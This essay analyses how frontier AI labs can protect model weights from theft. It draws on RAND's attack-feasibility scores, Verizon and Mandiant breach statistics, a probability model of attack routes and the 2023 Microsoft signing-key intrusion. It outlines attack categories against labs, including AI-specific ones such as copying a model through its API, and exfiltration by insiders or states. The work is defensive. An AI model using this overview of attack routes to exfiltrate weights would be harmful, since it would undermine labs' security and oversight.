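A rule against copying the weights has no effect on a thief who is using an engineer's account. Honest employees also make mistakes. Suppose a thief sends 500 employees a link to a fake login page, and each has a 1% chance of typing in a password. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. Training that halves each person's chance of a mistake lowers that chance only to 92%.

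A hardware security key makes the same mistake much less harmful. This small device proves who the user is and responds only to the genuine site, so the thief cannot log in with the password alone. RAND asks for such keys at SL2 for sensitive actions. Similarly, the lab loses nothing if an engineer breaks a rule by trying to copy the weights through an interface that never returns the file.

Some attacks also succeed against people who follow every rule. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It estimates that attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. A lab that installed every patch within an hour would still have been exposed for that week.

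The known leaks also support the case for technical controls. People who received LLaMA could pass it on only because they had the files. Access through an interface would have prevented that, whether or not they respected the licence. The same leak can therefore count as a failure of trust or as a missing technical control, so individual cases will not settle the dispute.

### How feasible is each kind of attack?

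RAND's feasibility scores allow a broader comparison. They run from 1 (at most a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80%).

The chance depends on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is unattractive rather than hard. For example, military takeover scores only 2 even for the most capable states, although they have armies.

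The experts imagined the target as an average technology company with SL1 defences. If an attack consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the target also has that defence. Most of them commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND ignored claims that known cases contradicted, and describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion.

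Averaging the scores within each of RAND's nine categories gives this comparison, from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5):

| Category of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Undermining the access control system | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
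| Bypassing the main security system | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human intelligence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Passwords and logins are the best route for attackers up to the level of organised criminals and insiders (OC3). The score for human intelligence, which means bribing, threatening or planting people, varies the most between attackers, from the lowest possible for amateurs to the highest possible for top state operations.

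The same scores can be sorted by the main weakness behind each attack:

| Main weakness | Attacks | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 13 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Procedural | 8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Administrative | 9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Physical | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Procedural weaknesses have the highest average for the first four classes, and administrative weaknesses have the highest for the fifth. Much of their lead over technical weaknesses comes from difficult attacks that lower the technical group's average. These include four ways to undermine the access control system, such as breaking its encryption, and two ways to copy a model through its API.

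Without those six, the technical average rises to 3.4 for OC3 and 4.1 for OC4, about level with procedure, and to 4.7 for OC5, above procedure. The average for procedure remains clearly higher only against amateurs and against professionals making a moderate effort (OC2), where the technical averages are 1.4 and 2.0.

A thief can also choose the easiest attack, so the average doesn't matter to him. For OC3, two attacks score 5. Tricking staff exploits a mainly procedural weakness, and turning limited access into wider access exploits a mainly technical one. The same thief would probably use both, the first to get into the network and the second to get closer to the weights.

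The scores also describe a company that has done little about security, so they cannot show which weaknesses remain at a lab that has fixed its patching and passwords. They date from 2024, so they probably understate how easily attackers using AI can exploit software flaws.

### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones contribute most to security. They therefore had no shared answer on whether procedure or technology matters more. They disagreed more about the higher levels, especially over measures that would harm a lab's productivity, collaboration or culture.

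Respondents agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spies, suppliers and break-ins, so the administrative and physical averages above are less reliable than the procedural ones. They also disagreed more about state attackers than about weaker ones, so the figures on the right of both tables are the least reliable.

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. This supports the case for policy, since managers decide who gets access. But the experts also overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of confidential computing and of modern, well-built security infrastructure, which lets a security team monitor systems and respond to incidents. Both are largely technical, though they need people to run them well.

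Experts disagreed almost completely about top state operations. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a lab can reach sufficient security mostly with known methods, but if the second is right, neither better rules nor better hardware will protect the weights from a sufficiently determined state.

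RAND (2024) named seven priorities for labs when it announced the study. Three are mainly matters of procedure and policy: keeping copies of the weights in a few monitored places, cutting the number of people with access, and running a programme against insider threats. Hardened interfaces and confidential computing are technical. The other two, outside testing and several layers of defence, can cover every kind of weakness. None of the seven was widely used at the time, though RAND thought labs could introduce all of them within a year.

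People matter even more, relative to technology, when the target is a lab's research methods. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, even amateurs. In the scores for weights, by contrast, amateurs get 1 for every form of human intelligence. An employee can accidentally reveal a method in conversation, but is unlikely to give away 2 TB of weights that way.

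### Two sets of breach statistics

Thefts of other data are much better documented. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) introduces the US telecoms company's latest annual study of data breaches. It covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the study includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025.

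| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Began in another way | Stolen credentials 13% | Voice phishing 11%, access from an earlier intrusion 10%, email phishing 6% |
| Involved human failings | People contributed to 62% | The "vast majority" involved human and systemic failures |

Voice phishing means tricking someone over the phone. The 62% figure comes from eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. A reader could conclude from either study that software flaws are the main problem or that people are, depending on which row they look at.

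The first two rows count how a breach began, so each breach has one main entry point. The last row counts breaches in which people played any part at any stage. If an intruder gets in through an unpatched server and then uses a password that an employee left in a file, the breach can count towards both the 31% and the 62%. Based on these two figures alone, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 31% of breaches.

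The human figure also combines different causes. DomainTools reproduces a breakdown from Verizon's 2025 study that lists credential abuse at 32%, social actions such as phishing at 23%, errors at 14% and interaction with malicious software at 7%. These categories overlap. Credential abuse counts as human, although the cause may be technical, such as a login system without multi-factor authentication.

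A breach that begins with a software flaw may also result from poor procedure, such as slow patching. Hive Security (2026) reports that, in Verizon's latest data, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38%.

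This finding and Mandiant's, that exploitation starts a week before the patch, can both be true. The first victims of a new flaw have no patch to install, while many companies attacked a month later have not installed the one available. A frontier lab is more likely than most companies to be among the first victims, because a well-equipped attacker may save its best methods for such a target. If so, faster patching would help a lab less than these averages suggest.

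The ranking also changes with the type of system. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, exploits accounted for only 6% of intrusions, according to SecurityWeek. Voice phishing led with 23%, followed by compromised third parties at 17%, stolen credentials at 16%, email phishing at 15% and insiders at 14%. One likely reason is that cloud providers patch much of the software, while customers still choose passwords and permissions. SecurityWeek also says voice phishing ranked first largely because of two criminal groups, so the ranking reflects those groups' habits as well as victims' weaknesses.

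Both studies cover breaches across many industries and many kinds of data, rather than weight thefts specifically, and include only breaches that somebody discovered. Mandiant's percentages also leave out cases where investigators could not establish how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Those cases may well include some of the most skilful intrusions. Of the attacker groups Mandiant tracked in 2025, 41% were after money and only 16% engaged in espionage, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026).

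A criminal who wants a ransom can also choose any company with a weak spot, but someone who wants a particular lab's weights has to find a weakness in that lab. The statistics are decent evidence about how outsiders first get into ordinary company networks, but weak evidence about how they would get from there to well-guarded weights.

### Why no kind of weakness has a fixed share of the risk

Suppose a lab faces four separate routes to its weights, one for each kind of weakness. The following probabilities are invented. In a given year, a thief has a 20% chance of success by the technical route, 30% by the procedural, 25% by the administrative and 5% by the physical. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

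P = 1 − Π(1 − p) = 1 − (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 0.60

Here *p* is the chance for each route, and Π means multiplying the terms for all the routes. The lab can now compare possible improvements:

| Improvement | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Halve the technical route | 55% |
| Halve the procedural route | 52% |
| Halve the administrative route | 53% |
| Halve the physical route | 59% |
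| Close the procedural route completely | 43% |
| Halve all four routes | 35% |

With these numbers, procedure is the best place to start. But halving the risk from the technical route might cost a tenth as much, and then the lab should probably do that first. Perfect procedures would still leave a 43% chance of theft, so the lab shouldn't neglect its other weaknesses.

Real thefts often require several weaknesses on one route, and their probabilities multiply. If a thief needs an unpatched browser (40%), overly broad permissions (50%) and an outgoing connection with no limit (50%), his chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Completely fixing any one of the three would stop him, so each is responsible for the whole 10%, and the three shares add up to 300% of the risk.

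An investigator can reasonably blame the patch, the manager who granted the permissions or the missing limit. But calling the theft 40% technical requires a rule for dividing the blame, and a different rule would give a different figure. The lab needs to know which of the three it can fix most cheaply and reliably.

These calculations also assume that the weaknesses are independent, and a poor security culture breaks that assumption. Suppose every lab has three layers of protection. At half of the labs, managers take security seriously and each layer fails 10% of the time. At the other half, they don't, and each layer fails 50% of the time. The average layer fails 30% of the time, so someone who assumes independence would calculate the chance of all three failing as 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

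The actual average is 6.3%, more than twice as high, because the risk is 0.1% at the well-run labs and 12.5% at the badly run ones. With three separate routes instead of three layers, the same mistake overstates the risk. The formula gives a 66% chance of theft, but the actual average is 57%. Neither average is much use to a particular lab, because its own risk with three routes is 27% if it is well run and 88% if it is badly run.

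Culture is hard to place in this comparison because it comes under management but also affects how likely technical and physical attacks are to succeed. A lab that counted only the attacks that directly exploit a management decision would underestimate the effect of culture.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email at the US State and Commerce Departments and 20 other organisations, along with hundreds of individual accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, traces the attack to a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge that certification.

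Several things had to go wrong:

| What went wrong | Kind of weakness | If it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 | Unknown | They could not have forged logins with it |
| Microsoft did not retire the key in March 2021 as planned | Procedural and administrative | The key would have been useless in 2023 |
| No alert told staff how old the active keys were | Technical and procedural | Somebody might have retired it later |
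| Business email accepted a key meant only for consumer accounts | Technical | The hackers could have opened only consumer mailboxes |
| Microsoft let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network | Procedural | The hackers would have lost their way into Microsoft in 2021 |

Microsoft believes the intrusion in the last row is connected to the 2023 attack but has given no specific evidence, so the two may be unrelated. It investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, from an insider to a quantum computer, and nine months later it still did not know which was right. Even an unusually thorough investigation therefore did not establish what kind of weakness started the chain.

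Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand. It stopped replacing them in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, without introducing another process. It had already automated the replacement of its business keys and intended to do the same for the consumer ones. The best remedy for this procedural weakness was therefore software, which was missing because Microsoft had not finished the work.

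The mistake in business email was more clearly technical. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a common service that listed the valid keys for both systems, but it did not adequately update the programming tools meant to tell the two apart. The lapse in replacing keys was a separate failure in the consumer login system, which Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Department staff had written their own alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a record of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft supplied that record only with a more expensive licence, so its pricing decision left customers without that licence less likely to notice an intrusion.

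The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". Such findings call for a little caution, because every delayed repair looks like negligence after a breach, and investigators rarely examine companies that made similar mistakes but were lucky. But the Board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. This comparison is better evidence than the breach alone, because those companies faced similar threats and made different choices.

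The case supports both sides. The State Department's official mail would have been protected if Microsoft had retired the key on time or if the check in its email software had worked correctly. The finding about culture explains both failures, but the faulty check was still a technical flaw. The Board suggested that Microsoft consider holding back new features until it had made substantial security improvements, a management decision that would give engineers time to fix the technology.

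A similar failure could expose weights if a lab used one long-lived key to certify access to every system. A thief could start by stealing that key, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper, rather than a weights file of several terabytes.

### How the answer changes with the attacker

Ordinary good practice probably matters most against professionals making a moderate effort. RAND says the main concern at SL2 is leaving no "blind spots", and it tells labs to prioritize defending against the most common attacks by enforcing email security, password rules and multifactor authentication correctly. Labs can buy the necessary technology. When their defenses fail, it is usually because they applied that technology to 95% of their systems and overlooked the rest.

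The scores show a similar pattern. Nine attacks score 1 for criminals and insiders but higher for at least one class of state operation. (RAND counts eight in its text, but nine rows of its table fit.) Five are mainly physical, two technical and two administrative. None is mainly procedural, probably because a forgotten copy or an exposed password is easy enough for a criminal to use. Better procedures close routes that are open to nearly every attacker, but states still have other routes.

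From SL3 on, a lab has to assume that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as a zero-day or an employee's access. RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". If a large program can read the weights, such an attacker will eventually find a flaw in it. Patching known flaws is then less useful than replacing the program with a much smaller one.

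SL4 puts critical protections in specialised hardware because an attacker with many zero-days may control any ordinary computer, including the one that enforces the lab's rules. The attacker can get past a separate device with no other function only by finding a flaw in it or getting physical access to it. The case for technology is strongest here, because careful staff cannot make up for a computer the attacker controls.

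Yet management matters more at this level too. The same benchmark includes putting leak prevention above a lab's other goals. For OC5, eight of the nine administrative attacks score 5, compared with five of the 13 technical ones. Special hardware can stop a bribed researcher from copying the weights, but the lab still has to trust the people who design, install and approve it.

Against a strong attacker, improving only one kind of defence achieves little. If the invented probabilities are instead 60% each for the technical, procedural and administrative routes and 30% for the physical one, the chance of theft is about 96%. Halving either the procedural or the technical probability lowers it to 92%. Halving all four probabilities lowers it to 71%, which is still bad but a much larger improvement.

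Some cheap procedures remain valuable even against states. In Kutscher's figures, espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. If a lab limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, an intruder could send out a 2 TB model five times in 122 days. The limit protects the weights only if somebody notices the intruder much sooner.

Spies used a malicious program that stayed on victims' network equipment for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the program, they could no longer see how it had got in. Companies could decide to keep logs for two years, which would require some storage but no new technology.
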